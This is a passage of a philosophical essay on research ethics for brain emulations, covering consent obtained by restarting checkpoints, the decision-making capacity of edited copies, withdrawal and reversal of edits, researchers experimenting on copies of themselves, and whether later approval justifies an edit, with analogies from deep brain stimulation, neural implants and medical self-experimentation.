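A team can easily manufacture agreement by restarting an emulation from the same checkpoint and asking for consent again, because the new copy does not remember earlier requests as a hospital patient would. Suppose a volunteer's copies refuse 19 times in 20, and the answer depends on small things such as mood or who asks the question. If the team restarts the checkpoint 60 times with slight variations, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. The team can then save the copy that agreed, run it 3,000 times and truthfully report that every subject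 agreed.

Choosing among volunteers can go wrong in a similar way. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, because if there were demand for compliance, an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, raises the possibility that people will select digital workers for liking a condition much like slavery. *Digital Minds* describes minds that merely serve humans as a possible moral tragedy, even if they consent enthusiastically.

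Whether selection is respectful depends on how the team treats refusals. The team lets the copies' answers limit what it does if it asks once, records the answer, looks after the copies that refuse and stops using a volunteer whose copies mostly refuse. It does not if it keeps looking until it finds someone who will put up with the trial it has already designed. An outside committee could check by looking at the range of requests a volunteer's copies accept. Copies that accept a month of memory tests but refuse a month of simulated bereavement are evidently considering the question. A volunteer whose copies accept everything may be very generous or may be unable to refuse, and the committee should find out which before letting the team build a programme on that person.

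### Consent that arrives too late

Bradley and Saad consider whether OpenMind could justify its treatment of Emma by getting her consent. They call the obstacle a start-up problem. Emma can consent only after a long process has given her coherent thoughts and shaped her values, but that process is part of what requires her consent. By the time she can agree, OpenMind has already carried out much of the treatment and influenced her answer.

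One response is to create minds that are willing from the start. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious instrument from a paper by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its makers give it a deep desire to dive into the sun and send back data, and it joyfully affirms its mission. Bradley and Saad doubt that this is clearly permissible, since a being that would die for a trivial purpose seems to lack self-respect, and its makers may have denied it a chance to reflect on its values. They also argue that Emma's case is different, because OpenMind can't write in her values at the start and has to cultivate them.

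The working-memory volunteer is better placed than Emma. She had a life and values before the team did anything, so somebody could consent first. The problem comes back if her first emulation doesn't work properly and the engineers have to adjust it. If it wakes frightened and refuses to cooperate, they may not be able to tell whether the scan was faulty or the emulation is an accurate copy of someone who has changed her mind. If they keep adjusting it until it is calm and willing, they will have partly produced its consent. They could reduce this danger by deciding in advance to judge the copy's accuracy by tests of memory and perception, and not by its willingness to take part.

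Consent can also lapse. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma's agreement at one stage would not guarantee her agreement at another, because her mind changes so much in between. The volunteer's copies start to change when they are edited, so the volunteer's consent may not hold for them after that.

### Losing control of the scan

The short story "Lena", by the writer qntm, imagines what could happen to a volunteer's permission over a longer period. It is written as an encyclopaedia article about a 2031 brain scan of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. At first, Acevedo or an organisation he founded approves each copy sent to another laboratory. Then people share the scan without permission, and American courts decide that he has no right to control its use. By the time of the article, his copies have together lived more than 152 billion subjective years. Users have standard procedures for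 making the copies cooperate, and avoid telling them that the original Acevedo is dead, because the news makes them withdraw.

The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of what would happen to real scans. Readers in stickynotememo's discussion thread *Lena by qntm (2021)* quote qntm's later explanation that it is about employers who no longer have to see their workers as human. The story still illustrates a gap in the volunteer's form. She can read the plan for the working-memory trials and judge its risks, but anyone who obtains the file can run a different experiment, and she can't give informed consent to experiments nobody has described to her. Her permission should therefore name the team, the purpose and a maximum number of subject-years, and the team should have to delete the scan or return it to her control when the trials end.

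Acevedo eventually calls the upload the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy permanently deleted. A real volunteer who came to feel that way should be able to stop the team from starting any more copies from her scan. But if a copy already running has spent ten years making a life for itself and wants to continue, she can't withdraw on its behalf, just as she couldn't make it stay in the trial if it wanted to leave.

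## Capacity to decide and the right to withdraw while a mind is being edited

A month into the working-memory trial, a variant may ask to leave or to have a stronger version of the edit. The volunteer's signed consent doesn't oblige the variant to stay. But the team has changed the mind making the request, so they need a way to judge how much weight to give it.

Doctors have a similar problem when illness or treatment affects a patient's judgement. They assess the patient's decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision. A patient may have the capacity to agree to a blood test but not to choose between two complicated operations.

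### Four abilities and an interview

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divided capacity into four abilities. A person must understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to her, reason with them to compare her options, and express a choice. A volunteer who understands that the edit harms 1 copy in 1,000, but is certain it could never harm her, does not appreciate the risk.

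The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, or MacCAT-CR, tests these abilities in people considering joining a study. It has 21 questions and takes about 20 minutes, according to *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*. The interviewer adapts the test to the study, describes what will happen, and then asks the person about what they heard. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* says that each answer scores from 0 to 2 and that 13 of the questions test understanding. In the working-memory trial, the interviewer might ask a copy what could go wrong, whether it believes this could happen to it, and why it would rather take part than not.

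The test has no pass mark, and the interviewer uses the scores as a guide. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites a review of 23 such instruments, which found the most evidence for this one and its counterpart for medical treatment. *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* notes that no gold standard exists, and that the better tools still depend on a clinician's subjective judgement.

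The working-memory edit might raise a variant's score, because holding more items in mind makes it easier to follow a long description of a study. A higher score would not show that the variant still makes decisions the way the volunteer does.

### Changing the choice without impairing the chooser

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which a treatment can affect a patient's decisions. A threshold effect gives patients capacity or takes it away, while a supra-threshold effect leaves capacity intact but changes what they choose. The paper's main example is deep brain stimulation, in which a device in the chest sends current through electrodes in the brain, usually to treat a movement disorder.

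Ruth, a fictional patient, illustrates the supra-threshold effect. She has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable, or a harder one that might remove the cancer. When the stimulator is on, her mood is low and the harder operation doesn't seem worth the risk, but when it is off, she feels able to face that operation. She passes the legal test of capacity in both states.

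An edit could do the same to a variant. Suppose a copy agrees to a stronger edit only if

B > p × L,

where B is how much she values taking part, p is the chance of serious harm, and L is how bad she thinks that harm would be. Let B be 1 and p be 1 per cent. Before the edit, L is 200, so the expected loss is 2 and she refuses. The edit makes her care less about her own future, L falls to 50, the expected loss falls to 0.5, and she accepts.

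She gives the same correct figure for the risk both times, and she knows that it applies to her. The interview would probably not detect the change in her reasoning either. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a related test for treatment, in which part of the reasoning score depends on whether the choice follows logically from the person's own explanation. Her old and new choices follow equally well from the values she held when she made them.

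The interview could also miss a variant that reasons well but can't act on its reasons. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgery to implant a stimulator, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the current. A variant with poor impulse control might explain clearly why it should leave the trial but stay in it anyway.

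The team shouldn't add a fifth requirement that a variant's values match the volunteer's, because wanting something different doesn't by itself make a variant incompetent. People's values change after a bereavement or a religious conversion, and nobody takes away their right to decide. Meier and D'Sa likewise insist that a stimulator is no reason to presume that a patient lacks capacity.

Researchers can treat an edited variant's agreement more cautiously than its refusal. If a surgeon gives a patient a drug that makes her reckless, he shouldn't rely on her sudden enthusiasm for a second, experimental operation, but if the drug makes her timid and she refuses, he still may not operate.

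### The patient who decided with his stimulator off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, reported a real threshold effect in a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. A stimulator he had received three years earlier relieved his movement disorder but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. His doctors judged him mentally incompetent.

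When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, the patient's mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later wrote that the doctors had less and less margin as the disease progressed. The patient could be competent but severely disabled, or able to move but manic.

The doctors discussed the options with him while the stimulator was off. He chose to have it switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital, knowing that he would lose the ability to make such decisions.

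The doctors were right to ask him when he could judge, which in his case was without stimulation. Meier and D'Sa imagine the opposite case, an epileptic patient who can weigh a complex decision only when her stimulator is on, because otherwise she has seizures. Similarly, an edit might repair a badly scanned emulation, and the edited mind would then be the one to ask.

The doctors didn't have to settle which state was the man's true self. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested he may have felt more authentic with the stimulator on, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient reported.

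The emulation team can't always use the doctors' method. The Dutch patient lived in both states, whereas a copy restarted from the checkpoint has never had the edit and doesn't remember the trial, so asking it is more like asking the patient's twin. To ask the variant itself, the team would have to switch the edit off in the running brain, as the doctors did with the current. The team should therefore prefer edits that it can switch off, and should switch them off early, before other connections adapt. Even a stimulator's effects can take hours to fade, and some may become permanent after long use.

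The case also leaves open what to do when a patient is competent in both states but decides differently in each, as Ruth does. Meier and D'Sa consider five policies. Doctors could follow the decision the patient makes in her usual state, her latest decision, or her earliest. They could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again, or redesign the options until she makes the same choice in both.

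Following the earliest decision would bind a variant to whatever it agreed to before the edit, which would abolish its right to withdraw. Following the latest would protect that right but also let the team keep editing until the variant asked for more. Under a safer rule for the trial, the variant's refusal always stops the next edit, but its agreement allows that edit only if it also agreed to it beforehand.

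This rule could frustrate a variant that has good reasons for wanting more, perhaps because it sees possibilities that the volunteer couldn't. But the variant would lose only an experimental edit, and it could ask an outside committee for an exception.

### What it means for an emulation to withdraw

A patient who withdraws from a drug trial stops taking the pills and goes home. A variant that asks to withdraw might want to stop being tested, to stay as it is, to return to how it was before the edit, or to leave the laboratory with enough resources to live on.

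When an edited mind, or variant, withdraws from an experiment, its interests can conflict. The quickest way to stop the tests is to pause the variant, but a paused variant can't enjoy its freedom. If the edit isn't reversed, the variant keeps its improved memory along with any harm the edit is doing. If it leaves the team's computers, it needs another computer to run on, a simulated body, and money to pay for both, and a damaged variant may also need the team's care.

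A request to return to an earlier state is the most dangerous one to misunderstand. Suppose a variant can't stop rehearsing strings of numbers and begs the team to make her the way she was before. If the team restarts an earlier checkpoint instead of treating her, a healthy copy wakes, but the variant who asked may never run again, which on some views means that she has died.

*The ethics of explantation* discusses a similar problem that surgeons occasionally face, in which a patient wants an implant removed even though removal would harm them. Removal ends a treatment, which a competent patient has a right to demand, but it is also an operation, and doctors should not perform harmful operations. Removing an artificial heart at the patient's request would amount to killing them.

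The team should therefore ask what the variant hopes to gain. If she wants relief, the team should first try to remove the edit from her running brain, provided she accepts the risks. If she wants a healthy version of herself to exist and doesn't mind stopping, restarting the checkpoint gives her that. The team should keep her final state in either case, so that a misunderstanding doesn't become permanent.

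A team has to budget for supporting variants that leave, just as it does for copies that refuse at the start. If 150 of the 3,000 variants in the safety test left and each received 50 subject-years of support, that support would total half as many subject-years as the test itself. A team that hadn't planned for this would have a strong motive to talk variants out of leaving.

Departures can hide harm too. Suppose those 150 variants leave early, the team drops them from its results, and the other 2,850 show no serious harm. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1 in 950 on the rate of serious harm. But if 15 of the 150 left because the edit had seriously harmed them, the actual rate was 15 in 3,000, or 1 in 200. The team should ask departing variants why they are leaving, and treat unexplained departures as possible harms.

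### When a trial ends and the implant comes out

Some research subjects have already changed during an experiment in ways that conflicted with the research plan. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant from the company NeuroVista in 2010. It recorded activity on the surface of her brain and warned her of seizures early enough for her to take medication. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that she had no seizures when she did this and felt like a new person.

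In 2013 the company ran out of money. Leggett didn't want to lose the device, but nobody would be able to help if the battery failed, a lead broke or the site became infected, so surgeons removed it. Six years later she wept when a journalist asked her about it.

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the trial's 15 patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). Four felt more confident or in control. One said of the device, "it became me". *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) follows one patient over six years. It describes her lasting trauma after the implant was removed and the loss of abilities she had gained with it.

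But another patient, Hannah Galvin, hated her implant. It correctly warned her of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which she hadn't known she was having, and she became depressed. She complained but felt that nobody at the company took her seriously, and she was very relieved when surgeons took it out. A rule that everyone must keep the implant would have been as bad for her as compulsory removal was for Leggett.

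Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, conclude that leaving a study and agreeing to have the device removed are separate decisions, and that a patient should be able to leave and keep the device, with continuing support. They accept that her original agreement to removal may have been valid, but deny that it settles the matter once the device has become part of how she acts, because she couldn't have known beforehand what losing it would be like. Similarly, a volunteer who agrees that the team may reverse an edit after a month doesn't yet know what the edited variant will lose.

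Institutions can make removal the default without anyone deciding it is best. Zhao and Lin point out that the Chinese province of Hubei has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive brain implant but has no equivalent arrangement for keeping one. An emulation company could similarly come to treat restarting a checkpoint as the default, because it costs almost nothing, while supporting a variant costs money every year.

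Ethics committees could prevent this by asking about the end of a trial before it starts. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* found that Dutch committees seldom discussed removal, although they did discuss letting participants choose to keep the device in both of the brain-computer interface studies it examined. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of published studies, found that 83 per cent of them gave complications as a reason for removal, but they rarely included users' own views.

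Cassinadri and Ienca argue that sponsors and researchers have a moral duty to keep maintaining devices that support a patient's mind. The case for a similar duty to variants is stronger in one respect, because a variant can't do anything without a computer, whereas Leggett could live without her implant. A bankrupt emulation company also has less excuse for reversing an edit than a bankrupt implant company has for removing a device. Leaving an unsupported implant in someone's head is dangerous, but the emulation company could store a variant unchanged until someone else can run it.

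### Protecting a variant during the edit

The team could apply an edit in stages, each a tenth of its full strength, and ask for fresh consent before going on. Medical researchers already stage consent for other reasons. In the trial that *Sustaining remission of psychotic depression* describes, patients who lack capacity can enter the first phase if they are willing and a representative consents for them. To enter the next phase, they must have recovered enough to consent for themselves. The working-memory trial would instead start with competent subjects whose judgement might get worse.

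Editing a mind in stages lets a variant refuse while the change is still small, but it can also conceal a large change. Suppose each stage reduces the weight a variant gives to its own safety by 10 per cent, and the team investigates only if the weight falls by 20 per cent between stages. After ten stages, the weight is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent of its original value, and the team has never investigated. The team should offer every variant the same hypothetical gambles before the first edit and after each stage, and compare each set of answers with the first.

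An unedited copy from the same checkpoint could act as the variant's advocate. It would know what the volunteer cared about, and might notice a coldness or a strange joke that an interview would miss. Meier and D'Sa doubt that most clinicians know their patients well enough to spot subtle changes. They also note that doctors can't consult the same patient with the stimulator on and with it off at the same time. An emulation team could run the edited and unedited copies together and let them argue with each other.

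The argument between the advocate and the variant might not settle anything. Meier and D'Sa warn that a patient has no neutral viewpoint from which to compare her two states, and the two copies don't have one either. The advocate may mistake an improvement for damage, and the variant may think the advocate is timid or slow. The advocate also depends on the team and may expect to be edited next, which gives it reasons to exaggerate problems or to keep quiet about them. After five years of watching copies of itself undergo experiments, it may have changed more since the checkpoint than some of the variants.

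The advocate should be able to pause the trial and call for a review, but not to reverse the edit or consent to a new one on the variant's behalf. A competent variant should also be free to refuse the advocate's company. The advocate is also a person, whose time counts and who may want to leave. Providing one advocate for every variant would double the safety test to 30,000 subject-years, while one for every 20 variants would add 750.

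Outside monitors would be less vulnerable to pressure from the team, and a variant in Galvin's position would have someone outside the team to complain to. The monitors would have to allow for the hardware's speed. At a hundred times human speed, daily visits would be a hundred subjective days apart, and a 20-minute capacity interview would last 33 subjective hours unless the team slowed the variant down.

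Between visits, the variant needs a way to stop the trial on its own. The team could put a button in the simulated room that triggers a program outside the emulated brain to pause the run and alert the monitors. No edit to the brain could disable that program, but an edit could still make the variant too apathetic or too enthusiastic to press the button.

A better design for an apathetic variant would pause the run at the end of each subjective day unless the variant asked to continue. An eager variant would keep asking, so the advocate and the monitors need their own buttons to pause the run. Pressing any button should only pause the variant, because a variant that expected to be deleted or returned to the checkpoint against its will would be afraid to press its own. Since a paused variant can't ask anyone to wake it, the monitors should have to restart it by a fixed date, at human speed,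 and ask what it wants to do next.

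## Researchers who experiment on copies of themselves

The team's own researchers may be the most willing volunteers for the working-memory trials. One of them could test the edit on a copy of herself before anyone asks an outsider to take the risk, and she could cite medicine's long tradition of self-experimentation. The encyclopedia entry *Autoexperimentation* (Dagi, 1995, revised by Davis) quotes a rule that the physician George Pickering proposed in 1949. Under this rule, an experiment is probably justifiable if the experimenter is prepared to undergo the procedure and actually does so, but he shouldn't do it to anyone if he isn't prepared to undergo it himself.

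A researcher who tries her own treatment usually understands the danger better than an ordinary volunteer does. She also bears the danger herself, so she isn't using someone else for her own ends. Her willingness shows that she thinks the experiment is worth the risk, which is why the physician Henry Beecher recommended self-experiments "as evidence of good faith".

People have long objected to self-experimentation. An 1886 note, *No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, called a man who takes an untested drug to observe its toxic effects "a fool, albeit a noble one". In Harvard Gazette's *Scientists discuss experiments on self* (2004), the historian Susan Reverby criticises the idea that researchers may experiment on others if they are willing to experiment on themselves. She calls it the "pyrite rule", after fool's gold, because volunteers may have different worries from the researcher and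 be less willing to take risks.

*Self-Experimentation* concludes that a researcher's participation is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that other people may join a study. Ethics review and informed consent are better tests, and the researcher may be unusually bold or medically atypical. By March 1998, for example, more than 270 doctors and other supporters had volunteered to test a live HIV vaccine that some AIDS researchers considered too dangerous for people, but their courage didn't show that the vaccine was safe.

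### What the record shows

In 1929 the German physician Werner Forssmann wanted to show that doctors could safely pass a catheter into a living heart. His department chief forbade the experiment, so he did it in secret. He pushed a urethral catheter through a vein in his arm into his heart and took an X-ray as proof. According to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, his employer dismissed him. Two other doctors later refined the technique, and all three shared a Nobel Prize in 1956.

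In 1984 the Australian physician Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to show that it played a part in stomach ulcers. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, and treated it with antibiotics. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) point out in *Self-censorship* that Marshall understood the likely consequences much better than the doctors who doubted him. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

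More recently, the virologist Beata Halassy experimented on herself to treat breast cancer that had come back after surgery and chemotherapy. In 2020 she told her oncologists that she would inject the tumour with viruses from her own laboratory, and they agreed to monitor her and to step in if it grew or she became ill. *An Unconventional Case Study of Neoadjuvant Oncolytic Virotherapy for Recurrent Breast Cancer* (Forčić, Mršić and colleagues, 2024) describes seven injections of a measles vaccine strain and three of a second virus. In two months the tumour shrank from 2.47 to 0.91 cubic centimetres and came away from the muscle beneath it, and surgeons removed it. Halassy, a co-author of the report, was still free of cancer 45 months later. She also took a standard cancer drug for a year after the operation, so the viruses may not fully explain her remission. The report warns other patients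 not to treat themselves this way as a first resort.

These are famous successes. Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists* summarises a broader review by Allen Weisse (2012), who examined 465 recorded cases of medical self-experimentation from the past two centuries and found eight deaths. That is a death rate of 1.7 per cent, but the true rate could be very different. Researchers who die can't write up their experiments, and those who become ill for no useful result may prefer not to. If another 40 researchers had died in unrecorded experiments, the rate would be 9.5 per cent. But few people record harmless tests such as taking their own blood, and including these would lower the rate. Weisse's death count also excludes people who survived with lasting injuries.

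Self-experimenters who survive can also draw the wrong conclusion, because an experiment on one subject without a control proves little. In 1770 the surgeon John Hunter infected himself with discharge from a man with gonorrhoea, developed signs of syphilis, and decided that the two were one disease. The man probably had both diseases.

### The exception in the Nuremberg Code

The Nuremberg Code's ban on expected death or disabling injury ends with the words "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects". On one reading, a physician may take risks with her own life that she may not take with anyone else's. On a broader reading, a physician who joins an experiment may expose other people to the same danger. The word "also" fits the broader reading, and "perhaps" suggests that the judges were unsure about either.

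In *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, Annas (2010) argues that the judges should have left out the exception for researchers who also serve as subjects. He traces it to the prosecution's fear that the Nazi doctors would cite American yellow fever research from 1900 and 1901, in which a team led by the army doctor Walter Reed knowingly risked its subjects' lives. Andrew Ivy, a physician who advised the prosecution, had proposed an exception for such experiments, in which researchers served "along with non-scientific personnel". Annas thinks the court should have called the yellow fever experiments unethical, because when an experiment threatens other people's lives, the researcher's participation does nothing to justify it.

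The yellow fever experiments were also less heroic than their reputation. Reed's team agreed to experiment on themselves before they looked for volunteers. But MDDUS's *DIY research* explains that infected mosquitoes bit two junior doctors, James Carroll and Jesse Lazear, while Reed was safely in Washington. Both fell ill, and Lazear died at 34. Reed died a few years later after a colleague's error, and Dhai's *The research ethics evolution* notes that people wrongly believed he died because he had been a subject. The legend helped protect medical researchers from regulation.

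Pugh and colleagues take a more permissive view of experiments on oneself alone. They see little reason to interfere with someone who takes a risk in private and endangers nobody else. Once she presents the results as science, they think she should meet the standards of research, including a limit on reasonable risk. Annas says that someone who experiments only on himself isn't doing research at all. But he also says that "no plural exists for self experimentation", and he wants a committee to review any study with more than one investigator as a subject.

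### When the copy takes the risk

Suppose a researcher on the working-memory team starts a copy of herself and edits it. With present scanning methods, she would already have to be an emulation, as researchers are meant to be under the emulation-first strategy. At first, the copy understands the edit as well as she does, so it is better informed than any outside volunteer. It also shares her curiosity and her hope that the edit will work.

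But the researcher no longer bears the danger. She is more like Reed, who was in Washington, than Forssmann, who put a catheter into his own heart. On the earlier illustrative figures, the first run of a new edit has about a 9 per cent chance of disabling the copy. If the edit works, the researcher publishes the result and keeps her job.

The evidence of good faith is weaker too. Forssmann's experiment showed that he would risk his own heart, while the researcher has shown only that she will risk her copy. She might answer that she cares about the copy as much as herself, so risking it shows her confidence in the experiment, as a doctor shows confidence in a new vaccine by giving it to his own child. That is some evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't entitle the doctor to use his child for research, and the copy is an adult who can speak for itself.

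The virologist Chris Buck writes on his blog, cbuck, that an ethics committee refused to let him brew beer with a vaccine yeast from his laboratory, drink it and test his own blood for antibodies. He made the yeast again at home and drank the beer anyway. He argues that American research rules don't cover self-experiments, because the researcher can't fail to obtain his own consent.

The argument is reasonable for a man in his kitchen, but it fails for the researcher, because her copy can refuse while she agrees. Pugh and colleagues similarly think that worries about a researcher dominating a subject disappear when the two are the same person. But after copying, one of them controls the computer that the other runs on, so the worries return. Even someone who thinks the researcher and her copy are still one person should accept this, because the one at the controls can't feel the edit's effects.

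Copies correct some scientific weaknesses of traditional self-experimentation. Hunter had no copy of himself for comparison, but the researcher can compare her edited copy with an unedited one. Bias is harder to remove, because she and the copy both want the edit to work, and the copy may dismiss a frightening symptom as the result of a bad night's sleep. Someone with no stake in the edit should therefore score the tests.

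### Drawing lots after copying

The researcher could restore some of the risk by consenting before she knows whether she will be the subject. The team would pause her, start two copies from the same checkpoint and explain the plan to both. If both agreed, a computer would choose one at random to receive the edit, and the other would go back to work. When agreeing, each would face a 50 per cent chance of being the subject, and so about a 4.5 per cent chance of being disabled.

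Choosing the subject by coin toss is much closer to the old precedent of self-experimentation, because neither the researcher nor her copy can agree on the assumption that someone else will be hurt. In a larger trial, the risk to each is higher. If the team wants 20 edited copies and one researcher to carry on her work, it has to start 21 emulations of her, and each has about a 95 per cent chance of becoming a subject. A researcher who would accept a coin toss but not those odds has been relying on the belief that she will be the one who carries on the work.

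If two copies draw lots to decide which is experimented on, one of them escapes the consequences completely, whereas Forssmann faced the consequences of his decision whatever happened. The copy that loses the draw may also withdraw, for the same reasons as any other copy. Both know this in advance, so agreeing to the draw is less of a commitment than it seems, and the losers' behaviour is more informative than their agreement. If most of them withdraw once they know the result, the researcher was wrong about what she was willing to undergo.

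The team could also divide the rewards more fairly. The edited copy helped design the experiment up to the checkpoint and then underwent it. It should have at least an equal claim to the authorship, the savings and the job, and shouldn't lose them if the edit leaves it unable to work.

### Volunteering with a backup

In Live Science, Sandberg left open whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment if it expects the team to delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. Current views on self-experimentation forbid this, on the grounds that some things are never acceptable for the sake of science. But Sandberg pointed out that views about how much suffering and risk is acceptable have changed over time.

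Suppose an emulated researcher saves a backup at nine and then tries an edit that she expects to shut down her brain, painlessly, within ten minutes. The team restarts the backup at noon. The person who wakes has lost ten minutes of memories and gained a useful result. If having a close successor is most of what matters in survival, she has lost little, and forbidding the test seems overly strict in a society that lets people climb Everest. But if the person who ran the test was a separate individual, she died, and waking the backup did nothing for her. A researcher who sincerely holds the first view has a reasonable case for being allowed to act on it, as long as she can stop the test at any point.

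A day of agony is much harder to justify. Restoring a backup doesn't undo the suffering, and because the restored researcher doesn't remember it, she may cheerfully volunteer again. After 30 such days, she would still believe she had never been badly hurt. Before each new test, the team should at least show her recordings of the earlier ones, including anything she said when she wanted it to stop.

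Some critics of self-experimentation, including the philosopher Sissela Bok, hold that consent cannot justify certain levels of risk. People have always admired those who give their lives for others, which counts against this view, but admiring a rare sacrifice is different from building a research programme that requires one every day.

### Pressure, unusual subjects and missing review

Few scientists now work alone, and junior members of a team may find it hard to say no. Hurley describes the pharmacologists at Medicinalco, a Danish drug company, who in the 1940s routinely tested new drugs on themselves and were known as the "Death Battalion". Anyone who gave a blood sample got a glass of port, and the most prolific self-experimenter won a plastic skeleton at the annual dinner dance. It can't have been easy to be the one who never volunteered. At the Harvard panel, the research administrator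 Sarah Putney remarked that coercion is easier to spot than this sort of influence.

Copying could make the pressure worse. A junior researcher who refuses to take a drug can say she is afraid for her health. But if her living original or an unedited copy will be back at her desk the next day, her colleagues may think she has nothing to fear. She would also be exposing her memories to other people, including her boss. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) warns that the first people uploaded will have "quite literally no privacy".

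Massachusetts General Hospital's policy is to avoid studies on volunteers from the investigator's own department, because pressure can exist "in even the most harmonious situations". Two researchers in the Harvard audience replied that laboratory members who truly want to take part also deserve respect. The emulation team could satisfy both concerns by letting its staff volunteer only for another team's trials and having an independent body hold their files.

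Researchers are also unusual subjects. People who choose to work on emulation are probably less disturbed than most by waking up as a copy, so trials on them would underestimate how often other people panic. This matters less if the edit is meant only for the researchers. But *Autoexperimentation* lists a worry that investigators who are reckless with their own safety tend to become reckless in other parts of their work. If the project used only the people most willing to risk their own minds, it could end up with a reckless workforce, and the emulation-first strategy would depend on those same people to be careful with advanced AI.

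Outside review could catch some of these problems, but institutions disagree about whether self-experiments need it. Weisse wrote to ethics committees and found that some might refuse to approve any self-experiment. The committee in Halassy's case said that her report needed no review because she had experimented on herself. If a company could apply the same reasoning to copies, it could describe a programme of 3,000 runs as one employee's self-experiment and avoid review.

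American officials have ruled that self-experimenters must follow the same regulations as other researchers, including committee review. But those regulations probably don't cover emulations, so a living researcher at a federally funded laboratory could need permission to test a memory drug on herself but not to edit a thousand copies of her mind.

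## Whether later approval by the edited mind justifies the edit

A variant that has lived with the working-memory edit for a year might say it is glad the team made the change, even if it was frightened at the time or nobody had properly asked for its consent. People could use this post hoc endorsement to support three different claims: that the edit was good for the variant, that the team was entitled to make it, or that the edit worked as designed. The team would be tempted to treat the endorsement as proof that it had done nothing wrong.

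Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river when, unknown to both of them, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of the result and still demand compensation. An edit can also work as designed but be bad for the person, just as Hannah Galvin's implant correctly detected her seizures but left her depressed. And a variant might feel much sharper after an edit that hasn't improved its memory, which the team could discover only by testing its memory.

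### The case for later consent

In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about Margo) gave later approval a role in justifying parents' restrictions on their children. He describes these restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see their wisdom, and calls this "future-oriented consent". Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) uses actual consent as the basis for a fuller theory of coercive interference with people for their own good. Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979) quotes her conditions, which allow consent before or after the interference. Someone who never says anything can still count as consenting if they would consent when asked, or on learning some relevant fact.

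Critics replied that nobody can give permission for something that has already happened. Chwang answers that consent, whenever it is given, means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. A graduate student once cited one of his unpublished drafts and asked permission afterwards. Chwang hadn't wanted the student to cite it, but he didn't mind and said so.

A clear-headed variant could release the team from a debt in the same way, but the team needs more than that to justify the edit. Dworkin treats later approval as a limit on a power that parents already have, and researchers have no such power over adult copies. He and Carter both discuss interference for the person's own good, whereas the trials are mainly meant to benefit others. Chwang hopes that later consent could justify research in emergencies, when doctors may be unable to ask the patient first, but the emulation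 team can ask every copy before its edit.

Chwang also allows that in matters as intimate as sex, a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given earlier or later. Editing someone's brain is at least as intimate, so later approval shouldn't excuse an edit that the copy refused.

### Treatments that produce their own approval

The standard objection to relying on later consent is that the treatment itself can produce it. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) discusses a case from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers giving a patient shock therapy that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards she will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the therapy. Rawls thought this endorsement irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. The psychiatrist can say the therapy is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, but he can explain why she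 will be glad only by saying that he will have given her the therapy, which gives a cause of her approval but no reason for the treatment.

Howard thinks Rawls dismissed such approval too quickly, because all our values have causes. Children may come to love the piano because their parents made them practise, and their enjoyment is no less real. Chwang suggests asking whether the cause bypassed the person's own reasoning. If you drag a man back from an unsafe bridge, he can still judge for himself whether you were right, whereas brainwashing him into thanking you takes away his ability to judge that.

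The working-memory edit could be either kind of case. A variant might say it is glad because it can now follow proofs it couldn't follow before, and the team can check whether that is true. But if the edit has also raised the variant's mood, it may be glad about everything, including the edit.

Changes in values are harder to judge. A variant that cares less about other people after an edit will assess the edit by its new values, and may well approve of it. The emulation-first strategy needs emulations to keep human values, and the variant's approval doesn't show that it has kept them.

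### People who would be glad either way

Howard retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini circus family. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and the clown later blessed him for it on French television. Even if the father had correctly predicted his son's gratitude, he would have had no right to break the boy's legs.

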